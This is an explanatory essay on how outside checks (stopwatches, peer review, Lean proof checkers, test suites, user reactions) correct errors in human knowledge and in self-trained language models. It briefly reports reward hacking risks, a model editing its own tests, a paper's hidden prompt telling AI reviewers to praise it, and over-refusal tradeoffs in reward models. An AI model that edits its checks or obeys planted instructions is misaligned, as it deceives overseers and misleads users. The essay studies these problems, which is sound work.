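The theories that students inherited in Lille are a more worrying result for anyone who hopes to anchor a model this way. Of the 56 students who received a theory, only six received one that covered both factors. Those who learned only about keeping the weights near the axle built mostly balanced wheels. They therefore saw little of what an unbalanced wheel could do, and they did worse on questions about it than students who had received no theory. The stopwatch gave them accurate times, but only for the wheels they chose to build. Real-world feedback can't correct a false belief as long as that belief keeps people from trying anything that would expose it.

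A physical test also doesn't help learners who can't build on what came before. *Young children fail to generate an additive ratchet effect* describes chains of children aged four and a half to six who tried to build the tallest tower they could after seeing the two previous towers. They did no better than children who had seen none, although gravity tested every tower in the same way. The number of teachers matters too. *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* recounts an experiment with difficult tasks, such as tying complex knots, in which groups improved far more when each newcomer could watch five people instead of one.

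### Slow tests behind fast ones

Most of the consequences that might have corrected human knowledge, such as a famine or a lost war, come years after the mistake. In *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, the essayist Gwern explains how such late and crude feedback can still be useful.

A company that learned only from whether it went bankrupt would get a single yes or no for perhaps a billion decisions its staff made over the years. Even if each bankruptcy could rule out half of the remaining decisions, it would take about 30 bankruptcies to find one fatal decision among a billion. Real companies learn from sales figures, budgets and their managers' judgment, which provide daily feedback but can all be misleading. If they mislead the managers badly enough for long enough, the company fails, and its way of measuring itself disappears with it.

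Gwern calls the fast signal the inner loss and the slow one the outer loss. Nearly all the learning comes from the inner loss, and the outer loss determines whether that kind of learning continues. DeepMind used the same arrangement to train agents for a team video game in which players capture flags. Within each game, an agent learned from frequent small rewards for events such as taking a flag. An agent could collect plenty of these and still lose, for example by ignoring its teammates. So the researchers trained a population of 30 agents and regularly replaced the weaker ones with altered copies of those that won more matches. The copies also inherited the winners' reward settings, so rewards that led to bad habits disappeared. A fast signal can therefore be useful despite serious faults, provided that a slower, more reliable signal can be used to reject it.

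Gwern suggests that pain does this job for the body. People who can't feel it keep walking on broken legs and often die young. The surgeon Paul Brand spent years trying to help leprosy patients who had lost sensation. His team made gloves and socks that measured heat and pressure and gave a warning, but patients ignored the warnings when stopping was inconvenient. The team then added electric shocks, and some patients switched the device off to do something dangerous, then switched it on again. The sensors worked, but a signal does little to restrain people if they can turn it off whenever it gets in the way.

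Gwern is sceptical, however, that outer tests did much for most traditional beliefs. Cultures rarely die out, and when they do, their herbal remedies are seldom a major cause. People learn well from experience when they can practise often and get quick, objective results in a world that stays the same. Farming comes fairly close to these conditions, and traditional farming was reasonably good, though later methods greatly improved on it. Medicine does not come close, because many patients recover whatever the doctor does, and hope alone can make them feel better. Gwern concludes that hardly any traditional medicine works, apart from simple treatments like setting bones. European doctors bled their patients for about two thousand years. They could see the outcomes all along, but it was only in the 1830s that Pierre Louis, in Paris, systematically compared pneumonia patients bled early with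 those bled late and found that bleeding did far less good than doctors believed.

Other scholars put more weight on the successes. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich's best-known case is manioc, a root that can slowly poison people with cyanide unless they prepare it in a long series of steps. The cooks follow these steps without knowing what each one is for. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* accepts the example but points out that a copied procedure works only as long as conditions stay the same. When the usual materials run out or people move somewhere new, someone has to know why the procedure worked in order to adapt it.

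### Ideas that hang together

Physical consequences explain only part of what kept human knowledge on course. People did not die from getting a theorem wrong, and most who improved an idea did so before testing it. Steven Byrnes, who expected a model left to itself to get dumber, thinks that progress of any kind requires generating variations, selecting among them, and accumulating the survivors so that new variations can build on them. Evolution does this through mutation, survival and heredity. In science, people propose ideas, keep some of them and write those into the books from which the next generation learns.

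According to Byrnes, the selection can happen by experiment or by what he calls discernment, a person's sense that an idea is plausible and fits with everything else. He says a group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics, although they would have received no new data. Unlike AlphaZero, which could use the rules of chess to determine who had won, mathematicians had to judge for themselves which arguments made sense, and he thinks their judgment got better with use. One of his examples is Alexander Grothendieck, who rebuilt the foundations of a large part of mathematics. Grothendieck described himself as slow and clumsy beside his colleagues, but he had an extraordinary sense of which ideas were right.

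Byrnes compares experiments to fuel and discernment to the engine and steering wheel. Someone has to decide which experiments are worth running and what their results mean, and some scientists have made far more lasting progress than others from the same amount of measurement. This seems right, and it fits the wheel experiments, where students who had only five tries did not waste them on hopeless settings.

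Under the selection odds rule, though, discernment helps only if it accepts true ideas more often than false ones, and Byrnes's account does not fully explain why it should. Part of the answer is that natural selection tested our ancestors' judgment. The philosopher W. V. Quine, quoted by Gwern, wrote that animals that consistently draw the wrong conclusions "have a pathetic but praiseworthy tendency to die before reproducing their kind". That would explain good judgment about falling rocks and other people's intentions, but it is less clear why good judgment should extend to number theory.

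One of Byrnes's readers raised religion as a counterexample. Theologians have spent centuries carefully judging which doctrines are coherent, yet the best predictor of a person's religion is still the one they were born into. Religions contradict one another, so they can't all be right, and discernment has not led them to agree. It has largely produced agreement in mathematics, where scholars in Babylonia, India and China all knew how the sides of a right-angled triangle are related. The reader allowed that religious ideas might survive because they hold communities together, in which case they are selected for that effect rather than for truth.

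### Coherent and wrong

Philosophers have long debated this problem as an objection to coherentism, the view that a belief is justified by how well it fits with a person's other beliefs. According to the isolation objection, a set of beliefs can fit together perfectly and have nothing to do with the world. A detective novel can be consistent even though its events never happened, and so can another version that names a different culprit.

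Geometry is a clearer example of why checking for consistency can't replace measurement. In Euclid's geometry the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees, and in the geometry that János Bolyai and Nikolai Lobachevsky published around 1830 they add up to less. If either system is free of contradiction, so is the other. Consistency checks therefore can't show which one describes physical space, and physicists had to measure. Mathematicians study both systems to learn what follows from what, so for them an inconsistency is an error in the subject itself. That makes mathematics the most favorable case for discernment and a poor guide to how well it would work in medicine or economics.

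Agreement can still be very good evidence if the sources are independent and each does better than chance. Suppose there are ten suspects, and each witness picks out the guilty one only 20% of the time and otherwise names one of the nine innocent ones at random. One witness raises the chance that the named suspect is guilty from 10% to 20%. If three witnesses name the same person, the chance rises to 56%, and with five it is 86%, because each witness multiplies the odds of guilt by 2.25. If they were all guessing, that factor would be 1 and their agreement would mean nothing. If four of them were repeating what they heard from the fifth, the chance would still be only 20%. Coherence therefore strengthens the evidence only when the separate beliefs already have some contact with the facts.

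Laurence BonJour, who defended coherentism in 1985, answered the isolation objection by requiring a system of beliefs about the world to treat as reliable some of the beliefs that simply arise in people, such as beliefs about what they see when they look out of the window. This reply is reasonable, but it amounts to giving the system an anchor, and BonJour later abandoned coherentism.

### Criticism, replication and markets

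In 1879 the English mathematician Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring countries match. His colleagues accepted it for 11 years, until Percy Heawood found a mistake in it. Kempe had presumably checked the proof many times, but it needed a reader who had not written it and had something to gain from finding the mistake.

Without such readers, even direct contact with the facts may change nothing. *Human neural network model collapse*, an essay on why humanity avoids the collapse seen in self-trained models, gives the example of Galen, a second-century physician who learned anatomy largely by dissecting animals. European scholars taught from his books for more than a thousand years. According to the essay, when they did open human bodies, the professor read Galen aloud while an assistant held up the organ, and the students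 claimed to see what the text described. The essay cites no sources and simplifies the history, but errors like this did persist. Galen had described a network of blood vessels at the base of the brain that sheep and oxen have but people don't. Andreas Vesalius, whose 1543 book on anatomy corrected Galen, admitted that he used to keep an animal's head at hand so he could show students the network.

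Scientific institutions reverse this order by giving people a reason to put evidence above the book. Karl Popper said that a believer perishes with his false beliefs, whereas scientists try to let their theories "die in their stead". Because a theory can fail without its holder dying, ideas can be tested far more often and with much less harm.

How many errors an institution corrects depends on what its judges can check. Suppose that one in three new findings is true. Reviewers who read the papers but can't repeat the work might approve 60% of the true findings and 40% of the false ones, which would raise the share of true findings from 33% to 43%. Repeating the experiments works far better. If a repeat succeeds 90% of the time when the effect is real and 5% of the time when it isn't, 90% of the findings that pass are true. In 2015 a large group of psychologists published the results of repeating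 100 studies from leading journals. Nearly all the original papers had reported a statistically significant effect, but only a little over a third of the repeats found one. Reviewers had approved all the original papers, so expert criticism, though useful, had let through many findings that the repeats did not support.

A field also has to discard findings that fail. Byrnes points out that in a healthy science, the newest textbooks leave out ideas that turned out to be wrong, so students never have to unlearn them. A pool of training data that only grows has no such way to remove wrong ideas.

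Markets correct errors only roughly. Gwern describes a market as a weighing machine rather than a thinking machine, because it compares what people offer but can't come up with anything better. It can eliminate a bad company, though this may take decades. It doesn't reliably spread good methods, because companies can't copy themselves. A new division often has little in common with its parent company, and whatever made the parent efficient can disappear with its founders. Bankruptcy therefore sets a minimum standard but doesn't produce the steady improvement that evolution or a revised textbook can. Customers also punish only what they notice, so worthless medicines sold well for centuries.

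### What carries over to a language model

A model learns from a library that people have already corrected, an advantage no human generation had to the same degree. Its anatomy books no longer follow Galen, and its arithmetic has long been right. The model also reads many arguments in which people criticize one another's ideas, so it acquires some discernment as well as some facts, as Byrnes accepts. This helps explain why its judgments of its own work are useful at first. But those corrections cover only mistakes that people made and noticed, not errors the model introduces later. Once it trains on its own output, its repair rate depends on whatever new correction reaches it.

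The analogy with human knowledge is weakest where it relies on the number of critics. Human knowledge had millions of critics with different backgrounds and goals, many of whom would have been glad to prove a rival wrong. Copies of one model have the same parameters and tend to repeat the same false beliefs, so agreement among a million of them adds little evidence. Models from different companies are only somewhat more independent. A developer can quickly run more copies, but independent errors require different data, different training or different experience of the world.

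Having a body may not matter much for correction, although the lack of a body and inborn drives looks like another serious gap for a model, which has never been hungry or burned its hand. The game-playing agents improved without bodies, and the students in Lille would have learned as much from the stopwatch if they had felt nothing. Pain is effective because people can't switch it off. A model that can edit the tests it has to pass is like Brand's patients, who could switch off the signal meant to correct them. A developer can stop the model from editing its tests without giving it a body.

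Drives also determine, however crudely, what counts as going well, and that role is harder to replace. Nobody has to tell a hungry farmer that a failed harvest is bad. The wheel students wanted speed because the experimenters had asked and paid for it, and someone likewise has to decide what to measure when training a model. That decision can be wrong in ways that accurate measurement won't reveal.

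Any model that a company sells faces a slow outer test, because customers who keep getting bad answers eventually leave. But a cancelled subscription, like a bankruptcy, gives very little information about which of a billion answers was at fault, so most of what the model learns has to come from faster signals.

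## What can tools and computer checks supply?

Computer programs, such as the online shop's test suite, supply the fastest outside signals. An interpreter, which runs code in a language like Python, can report within a fraction of a second that line 12 divides by zero. A proof checker checks a mathematical proof written in a formal language and rejects any step that doesn't follow. A database returns a stored record, and a search engine returns documents.

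Developers can let a model read the result of a tool or check, such as an error message, and correct its current answer without changing its parameters. They can also turn the result into a reward and train the model on it, which changes how it answers from then on.

### One round of training

Suppose a developer asks a model for a function that checks whether a year is a leap year. In a round of reinforcement learning with a checkable reward, the model first writes several answers, in this case four. The first counts every year divisible by 4. The second does the same but leaves out years divisible by 100. The third correctly adds back years divisible by 400. The fourth has a missing bracket and doesn't run.

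Next, a program runs each answer on the years 1900, 2000, 2023 and 2024, and gives a reward of 1 if all four results are right and 0 otherwise. The first answer fails on 1900, the second fails on 2000 and the fourth crashes, so the rewards are 0, 0, 1 and 0.

The training software then subtracts the group's average, 0.25, from each reward. The third answer gets +0.75 and the others get −0.25 each. Researchers call these numbers advantages. Because of the subtraction, a correct answer counts for more when most of the other attempts failed.

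Finally, the update makes the tokens of the third answer more probable and those of the others less probable, in proportion to their advantages. If these were the only four possible answers, each with a probability of 25%, an idealised update would multiply each probability by e raised to the answer's advantage, then rescale the results to sum to 100%. The correct answer would rise to about 48%. Real updates are much smaller, and developers repeat them over thousands of tasks.

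If all four answers pass, or all four fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. A model that solves a problem once in 100 attempts will produce a group of four with both passes and failures only about 4% of the time. So this kind of training works best on tasks the model can already solve occasionally.

It also depends heavily on the tests. If the developer had tested only 2023 and 2024, the first three answers would have passed, each with an advantage of +0.25, and the update would have reinforced two answers that are wrong about the calendar along with the correct one.

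### Correcting an answer with tools

In 2023, Jie Huang and colleagues found that language models often failed to correct their reasoning without outside feedback, and sometimes replaced a right answer with a wrong one. CRITIC, a method published the same year, let models check their answers with tools such as a search engine and a Python interpreter before revising them, which worked better than revising without outside feedback.

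Models have since become much better at reviewing their own work. In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, without tools or internet access, as members of the Lean community (2025) noted. It left the hardest problem unanswered rather than inventing a solution. The Decoder's *OpenAI's math breakthrough might also mean AI is getting better* reports that a Stanford mathematician had been sending OpenAI the same unsolved problem with each new reasoning model. Earlier models returned wrong solutions, but this one recognised that it couldn't solve the problem.

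Developers also have copies of a model work together. Scientific American describes a prompt for an OpenAI model to divide a problem among up to 64 agents, and says that combining agents this way is known to reduce false proofs. This probably helps because errors in a long proof are scattered, so a second copy has a fair chance of catching them.

The 2023 finding therefore no longer holds for the strongest models, at least in mathematics. But much of their skill at self-review probably came from training on problems with checkable answers, and the online shop's model still can't learn from rereading its own work how the payment company treats order numbers.

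### Looking things up

A search might settle that if the payment company has put its manual online. Searching is the easiest way to add facts missing from the model's training. But unlike running a program, which shows what the program does, a search returns only what someone wrote, and the writer may have been a language model.

Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues audited nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers for references to articles that don't exist. About one paper in 277 from the first seven weeks of 2026 had at least one, up from one in 2,828 in 2023, according to Retraction Watch's *'Give this paper a good review'*. A model that searches for such an article to check whether it exists may find other papers that cite it. The same page describes a biomechanics paper with a hidden instruction telling AI reviewers to give it a good review, written in tiny letters the same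 colour as a graph. A model may follow an instruction like that, but the instruction can't change the sum a code interpreter returns.

Real papers can also mislead. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, a team at the University of Tennessee asked ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o, questions based on 21 retracted papers about medical imaging. ChatGPT's answers referred to retracted papers in five cases and advised caution in only three.

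Databases vary more in what they record. A line in the payment company's ledger exists because a payment went through, so a query that returned two charges for one order would have exposed the faulty repair. Other databases record what someone happened to know. In 2025, OpenAI researchers claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems from a website about the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the site, replied that "open" meant only that he knew of no solution. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that the model had found existing solutions that Bloom had missed. This was useful but added nothing new to mathematics.

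### Mathematics without a laboratory

A year later, OpenAI's models were solving open mathematical problems on a large scale. Mathematics is now the strongest case against the idea that AI needs physical contact with the world. Much of the evidence comes from Lean, a programming language in which people or models can write a theorem and its proof as code. Lean's kernel, a small program, checks each step of the proof against the basic rules of logic.

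Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* considers whether it is circular for one computer to check another's work. Programmers have written versions of the proof-checking kernel in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to be in the rest. The kernel also follows fixed rules, while a language model relies on statistics, so the two are unlikely to make the same mistakes.

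On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. One manuscript lowers the exponent for matrix multiplication, which describes how quickly the work grows with the size of the matrices, from about 2.37 to 2.25. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *New Math from OpenAI*, the model had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt, and each solution took about three hours' worth of computation on average. About 42% of the main results came with Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

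The next day, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts and revised 14 more. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of the three and a construction in the other two, which depended on it. Mowshowitz writes that all three came from the group without Lean proofs. Lean rejects a proof with a wrong sign in an essential step, so formalising the argument would have exposed the error. Infobae credits outside experts with finding it, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI found it in an internal audit. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Scientific American that he expected most of the results to be right or repairable, but he was worried about the more than half that had no Lean proof.

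Later that month, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which is about solutions to the wave equation. Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* reports that the proof covers every spatial dimension. The proof also settles the Kakeya conjecture, which is about how little room is needed to turn a needle. Mathematicians had previously proved that conjecture in up to three dimensions. Lean confirmed the result, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yapay zeka modelleri matematik, bilgisayar bilimi ve fizikte üç bilimsel sonuca*. In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude. The proof runs to about 17 million lines of Lean, far more than anyone could read. Hindustan Times reports that the organisation that develops Lean checked the proof and expressed "full confidence" in it.

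The selection odds rule helps explain why such a checker is so powerful. Suppose one in 100 of a model's proofs is right, and the checker accepts every right proof and one wrong proof in a million. The odds that an accepted proof is right are then about 10,000 to 1. A model can therefore produce a great deal of reliable new knowledge without a body, a laboratory or any users. The October manuscripts are better evidence about checking results than about training, though, because they don't show how much of the model's ability came from rewards of this kind. Mathematics is also unusual in that a proof is enough to settle a question, whereas proof alone could not settle the geometry of physical space.

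### What a valid proof leaves open

Lean checks that a proof establishes a given statement, but that statement may not be the one people meant. Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Lean's natural numbers start at 0, so somebody who forgets to exclude 0 has written a false statement, which a model can refute in one line because 0³ + 1³ = 1³. Lean would accept the refutation, and a developer who rewards every accepted answer would be training the model to look for such mistakes. In Lean's public benchmark, organisers therefore review each new problem carefully before adding it, and software verifies the solutions.

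A Lean proof also doesn't guarantee that the accompanying paper is right. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave a chatbot a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, along with a bad proof. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is −1 at x = 0, while the original expression is 1. When asked to write this argument in Lean, the chatbot found the correct factors and returned a valid proof of its own. Anyone who saw only that Lean had accepted the result might have concluded that the original argument was sound.

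Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. The proof, announced in September 2026, shows that solutions can break down in a finite time. One lemma in the paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives, but the closest Lean result needs five because it uses a different argument. They do not claim that the paper is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks that the Lean code contains a solution, but not the one in the paper. A model trained on the paper would then be learning from a version that Lean did not check.

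Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. That result covers all possible texts, so a mathematician can still compare a particular theorem with its translation. This takes much less work than checking the proof, because the statement is usually far shorter, although the mathematician must also check the definitions it relies on.

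Checking a proof doesn't show whether the theorem was worth proving. A model given a fixed reward for every accepted theorem might prove 1 + 1 = 2, then 2 + 1 = 3, and continue with similar sums indefinitely. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 of OpenAI's manuscripts in his field and considered seven of them relevant, and only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Mathematicians also want to learn something from a proof. Those interviewed for NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) said they believed the 166-page Navier–Stokes proof but had so far got very little understanding from it. Another of OpenAI's proofs extends Yuen's 2016 theorem. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen relies on the Lean version to presume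 that this proof is correct, and expects to need some time to digest it.

### Code that passes its tests

People can also use Lean to prove things about software. *Lean* (De Moura, 2026) describes an AI that translated zlib, a data compression library, and then proved the new code correct for every possible input, not only those in its tests. De Moura, who created Lean, says in Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* that such proofs used to cost ten times as much as the program, so they were worthwhile only in critical areas like cryptography. AI is making them cheaper, but they still require an exact description of what the program should do, which most software lacks. A proof about the shop's payment code could also rest on the same false assumption about order numbers.

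Most developers therefore rely on tests. SWE-bench Verified, a well-known coding benchmark, consists of 500 real bug fixes from twelve popular Python projects, according to Epoch AI. A model reads a bug description and changes the code, and the benchmark's tests determine whether it succeeded.

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated whether those successes would be good enough for the projects to accept. It recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes to accept, from three of the twelve projects. Without knowing whether a person or a model had written each change, they reviewed 296 changes by five AI models, nearly all of which had passed the tests, and 47 human fixes that the projects had already accepted. They approved only 68% of the human fixes, so METR adjusted for how strict or inconsistent they were. After this adjustment, they would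 still have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed.

METR's figures allow a rough estimate of how strongly passing the tests indicates that a change is acceptable. The five models made 475 attempts at 95 problems, and 265 passed. Before any adjustment, the maintainers would have accepted about 100 of those 265. METR assumed that the tests rejected no acceptable changes. On that assumption, about 375 attempts were unacceptable, and about 165 of them (44%) passed. Passing the tests therefore multiplied the odds that a change was acceptable by about 2.3. The true figure is probably higher, since the maintainers also rejected a third of the human fixes, but it is far below what a proof checker achieves.

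The maintainers often objected to the quality of the code, for instance because it was too long or ignored the project's standards. In other cases, the change broke something else or didn't fix the bug at all. Better tests could catch many of the bugs, but it is much harder to write tests for whether code is pleasant to maintain. METR points out that the models had only one attempt, while a human developer would normally revise the work after a review. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and current models may do better.

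Tests can also be too strict. In an analysis of coding benchmarks, OpenAI noted that programmers often write tests to confirm one specific change, so a different but equally good solution may fail. Training on such tests would teach a model to imitate the original programmer's choices.

### Practising in a simulated editor

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, tried to bring training closer to real work by copying the conditions under which customers use its model. According to its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company started from an open model, Kimi K2.5, trained it further on text that was mostly code, and then used reinforcement learning in simulated sessions. In each session, the model got a task, an isolated copy of a codebase, and the same kinds of tools as in the product for reading and editing files, running commands, and searching the code or the web. The training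 system scored a group of attempts at each task for correctness, brevity and good engineering practice, and did not reuse the task afterwards.

Many versions of the method divide each advantage by the spread of rewards in the group. Cursor left this step out because it can magnify trivial differences. Suppose four attempts are all correct, and one gets 1.01 instead of 1 because its code is slightly tidier. Its advantage is only 0.0075, but dividing by the spread raises it to about 1.73. The one correct leap-year function, alongside three failures, would get the same number. Training would then reinforce slightly tidier code as strongly as it reinforces the only correct answer in a group.

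Cursor added rewards for style and communication because correct code alone was not enough to make the model pleasant to work with. It also penalised habits like making a to-do list and leaving it unfinished. During training, the model began leaving long stretches of its reasoning in code comments, and at times it used no tool except the command line. Cursor's staff watched for such behaviour and occasionally adjusted the rewards. They also penalised effort, steeply at first and then more gently, so that the model would finish easy tasks quickly and keep working on hard ones.

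The training raised both Composer 2's average score and the score of its best attempt out of several. Sharpening alone, which makes a model produce its existing good solutions more often, would mostly raise the average. Cursor concludes that Composer 2 also learned to reach correct solutions it would not have found before. This is encouraging, but the evidence comes from the company's own tests.

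Those tests use tasks from real sessions by Cursor's engineers. The median task requires changes to 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two versions of SWE-bench, and the task descriptions are much shorter and vaguer. In one example, an engineer complains that a program reports failure even though its second and third attempts succeeded. The cause is a fault in a separate tool that converts the code before it runs, which the model has to work out from the code and the running service's logs. Cursor built its own benchmark partly because OpenAI had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified results after finding that leading models could reproduce some of the original fixes from memory.

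A simulated session can show whether the code runs, but the rewards for style and communication are Cursor's guesses about what its customers want. Cursor also trains Composer on Composer's interactions with real users, whose reactions can show where those guesses are wrong.

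## What can a deployed model learn from its users?

People constantly react to a model's work, mostly for their own reasons. A programmer deletes a suggested line because it is in the way, and someone repeats a question because the first answer didn't help. Few users rate the work, so a developer who wants to train on their reactions usually has to infer its quality from what they did next.

### The signals users leave

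Ratings are easy to interpret but rare. Users of Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, can press and hold a message to give it a heart, but they do this for only about one message in 1,000 (Han, Chen et al., *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, 2025).

Ratings also track quality only loosely. Meta put an earlier chatbot, BlenderBot 3, on a public website in 2022. For *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) paid crowdworkers to judge a sample of its messages again. The crowdworkers considered 89.7% of the messages that users had liked to be good, compared with 82.5% of unrated messages. They also approved of 53% of the messages that users had marked as nonsensical. Some of these disagreements may be the crowdworkers' mistakes, since the users knew what they had wanted.

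A written correction carries more information than a rephrased request. If a user writes "I said size 9", a developer can learn both that the answer was wrong and how to fix it. A rephrased request suggests that the answer lacked something but doesn't show what, and sometimes the user has just had a new idea.

Researchers disagree about how often users correct a model, even when they study the same conversations. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, used a language model to sort the user messages in WildChat, a public collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations. In 26.5% of the messages, the user tried again and gave some feedback. Another 4.8% repeated the request without feedback, and 1.25% expressed praise. Excluding opening messages, about 36% were attempts with feedback. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WildReward*, also used a language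 model to sort WildChat follow-ups, but classed only 17% as negative and 1% as positive. The results probably differ because Jin and colleagues counted any refinement of a request as feedback, while Peng and colleagues required an explicit complaint. A refinement such as "Could you make it shorter?" may mean that the answer was too long, or that the user liked it and now needs a version for a text message.

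What users do with a model's work can reveal more about its quality than what they write. A programmer who keeps a suggested edit has to work with the result, so they rarely keep it just to be polite. Programmers also accept suggestions and delete them a moment later, which is presumably why GitHub's *The road to better completions* counts the characters that users accept and retain, as well as the share of suggestions they accept. But people can only delete mistakes they notice, so the shop owner would have kept the faulty payment repair for months.

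The hardest signal to interpret is a user's silence about an answer. Peng and colleagues read some of the follow-up messages that expressed no opinion of the previous answer and found that 86% were new requests unrelated to it. Those users may have been satisfied or given up.

A user's departure is ambiguous too, because people leave either when they have what they came for or when they have lost patience. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, treat a reply within ten minutes as a good sign, which is reasonable for the social chatbots they build, but on a helpline a quick reply may mean the problem is still there. Whether someone comes back days later is more informative. Han and colleagues found that when the share of hearts a new user gave on the first day was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. But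 they warn that such slow signals are hard to predict from any single response.

### From chat logs to rewards

Meta released BlenderBot 3 partly to collect these signals. *BlenderBot 3* (2022) argues that paid crowdworkers can't supply enough conversations and may not share the interests of people who chat by choice. About 30% of the public participants sent toxic messages or tried to provoke the chatbot into bad behaviour. Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on users' ratings and crowdworkers' judgments, looked for ways to screen out hostile ratings, and used the result to make good messages more likely and bad ones less likely. Evaluators rated 94.4% of the new chatbot's responses as good, up from 85.3%.

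Later researchers mined conversations that had already taken place. *WildFeedback* (2024) turned complaints into training pairs, each containing the original answer and a rewrite that addressed the complaint. Peng and colleagues point out that a fixed set of pairs can't be used to score answers to new questions, so they trained a reward model instead. They had a language model sort users' follow-ups into five levels of satisfaction, from outright rejection to explicit thanks, then dropped the neutral ones, leaving about 186,000 labelled answers. The reward model matched or beat several conventional ones on most standard tests, although nobody had compared pairs of answers for it. It also improved when the same amount of data came from ten times as many users, as one would expect if different people make different mistakes.

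Mistakes that many users share are more dangerous than random ones. When a model rightly refuses a harmful request, the user often complains, so the log contains a complaint about a correct answer. Peng and colleagues corrected only 572 such labels, about 0.3% of their data. This raised the share of test cases in which the reward model preferred the proper refusal from 28.5% to 90.4%. But the reward model's accuracy on harmless requests that deserved a proper answer fell from 97% to 72%. Wilson and colleagues had also found that consistent errors did more damage than random ones.

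Reducing a correction to a score also discards most of its content. Jin and colleagues instead had a model rewrite its answer using the user's comment, then trained it to prefer the new version. To test this on mathematics, they simulated users who made comments like "Step 3 seems incomplete" without giving the solution. The average score on four reasoning tests rose from 26.5 to 31.8. However, the simulated users were unusually good critics because human annotators had already marked the errors.

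*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a way to learn from a user's complaint without needing the user to rewrite the answer. Suppose a user asks for a yes or no, gets a paragraph, and replies "I said YES or NO only." Developers can show the model the original question and this complaint, then recompute the probability of every word in its answer. Words that become less probable with hindsight probably caused the complaint, so training makes them less likely. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenClaw-RL*, combine this approach with ordinary rewards. A remark like "thanks, looks good" supplies only a score, while "you should have checked the file first" also supplies a hint about what to change. In their simulations, a personal assistant adapted to a user's preferences within about ten sessions.

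Models can also learn to use corrections better during a conversation. In *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning*, Cook, Antognini and colleagues (2026) trained models in simulated lessons. Another language model acted as the teacher and had the correct answer or a checker's results. Models trained this way on mathematics became better at using feedback on code, and they made fewer premature guesses when a question lacked necessary detail. But the lessons worked because the teacher had information that the student lacked, and a real user may not have such information.

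### A new model every few hours

Another drawback of mining old conversations is that they record people's reactions to an older model. Cursor avoids this by retraining its models on what users did in the last few hours.

It began with Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next edit and displays it as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

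0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only when p is above 25%, so training favours showing a suggestion above that threshold and nothing below it. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on possible further edits elsewhere in the code.

The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives about 1.01, so programmers accepted roughly as many suggestions as before but saw far fewer bad ones.

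Training of this kind needs data from the current model because of how it calculates an update. For each suggestion, the software works out which change to the model's parameters would make that suggestion more likely, multiplies the change by the reward, and averages over all the suggestions. In symbols,

∇J(θ) = E[R(s, a) ∇ log π(a | s, θ)]

where θ stands for the parameters, s for the state of the code, a for the suggestion, π for the probability the model gives it, R for the reward and J for the average reward. The average E must run over suggestions that the model with parameters θ would make now. After an update, the old suggestions no longer have the right frequencies.

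Suppose a model edits files it should have left alone in 20% of sessions, and one update reduces this to 2%. The old logs still contain complaints from 20% of sessions. A second update based on them would discourage these edits almost as strongly as the first, although few remain, and might also discourage edits that users want. Cursor therefore has to release each new version of a model and see how people respond before updating it again. For Tab, this took one and a half to two hours in 2025.

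Other experiments suggest that fresh data matters. Peng and colleagues used their reward model to train an eight-billion-parameter model in two ways. When the model learned from answers collected beforehand, its average score on six tests rose only from 58.1 to 58.6. When the reward model scored new answers during training, the average reached 62.6. In a live comparison by Nie and colleagues, people using a chatbot trained on recent conversations engaged with it 10.6% more than people using one trained on conversations with earlier versions.

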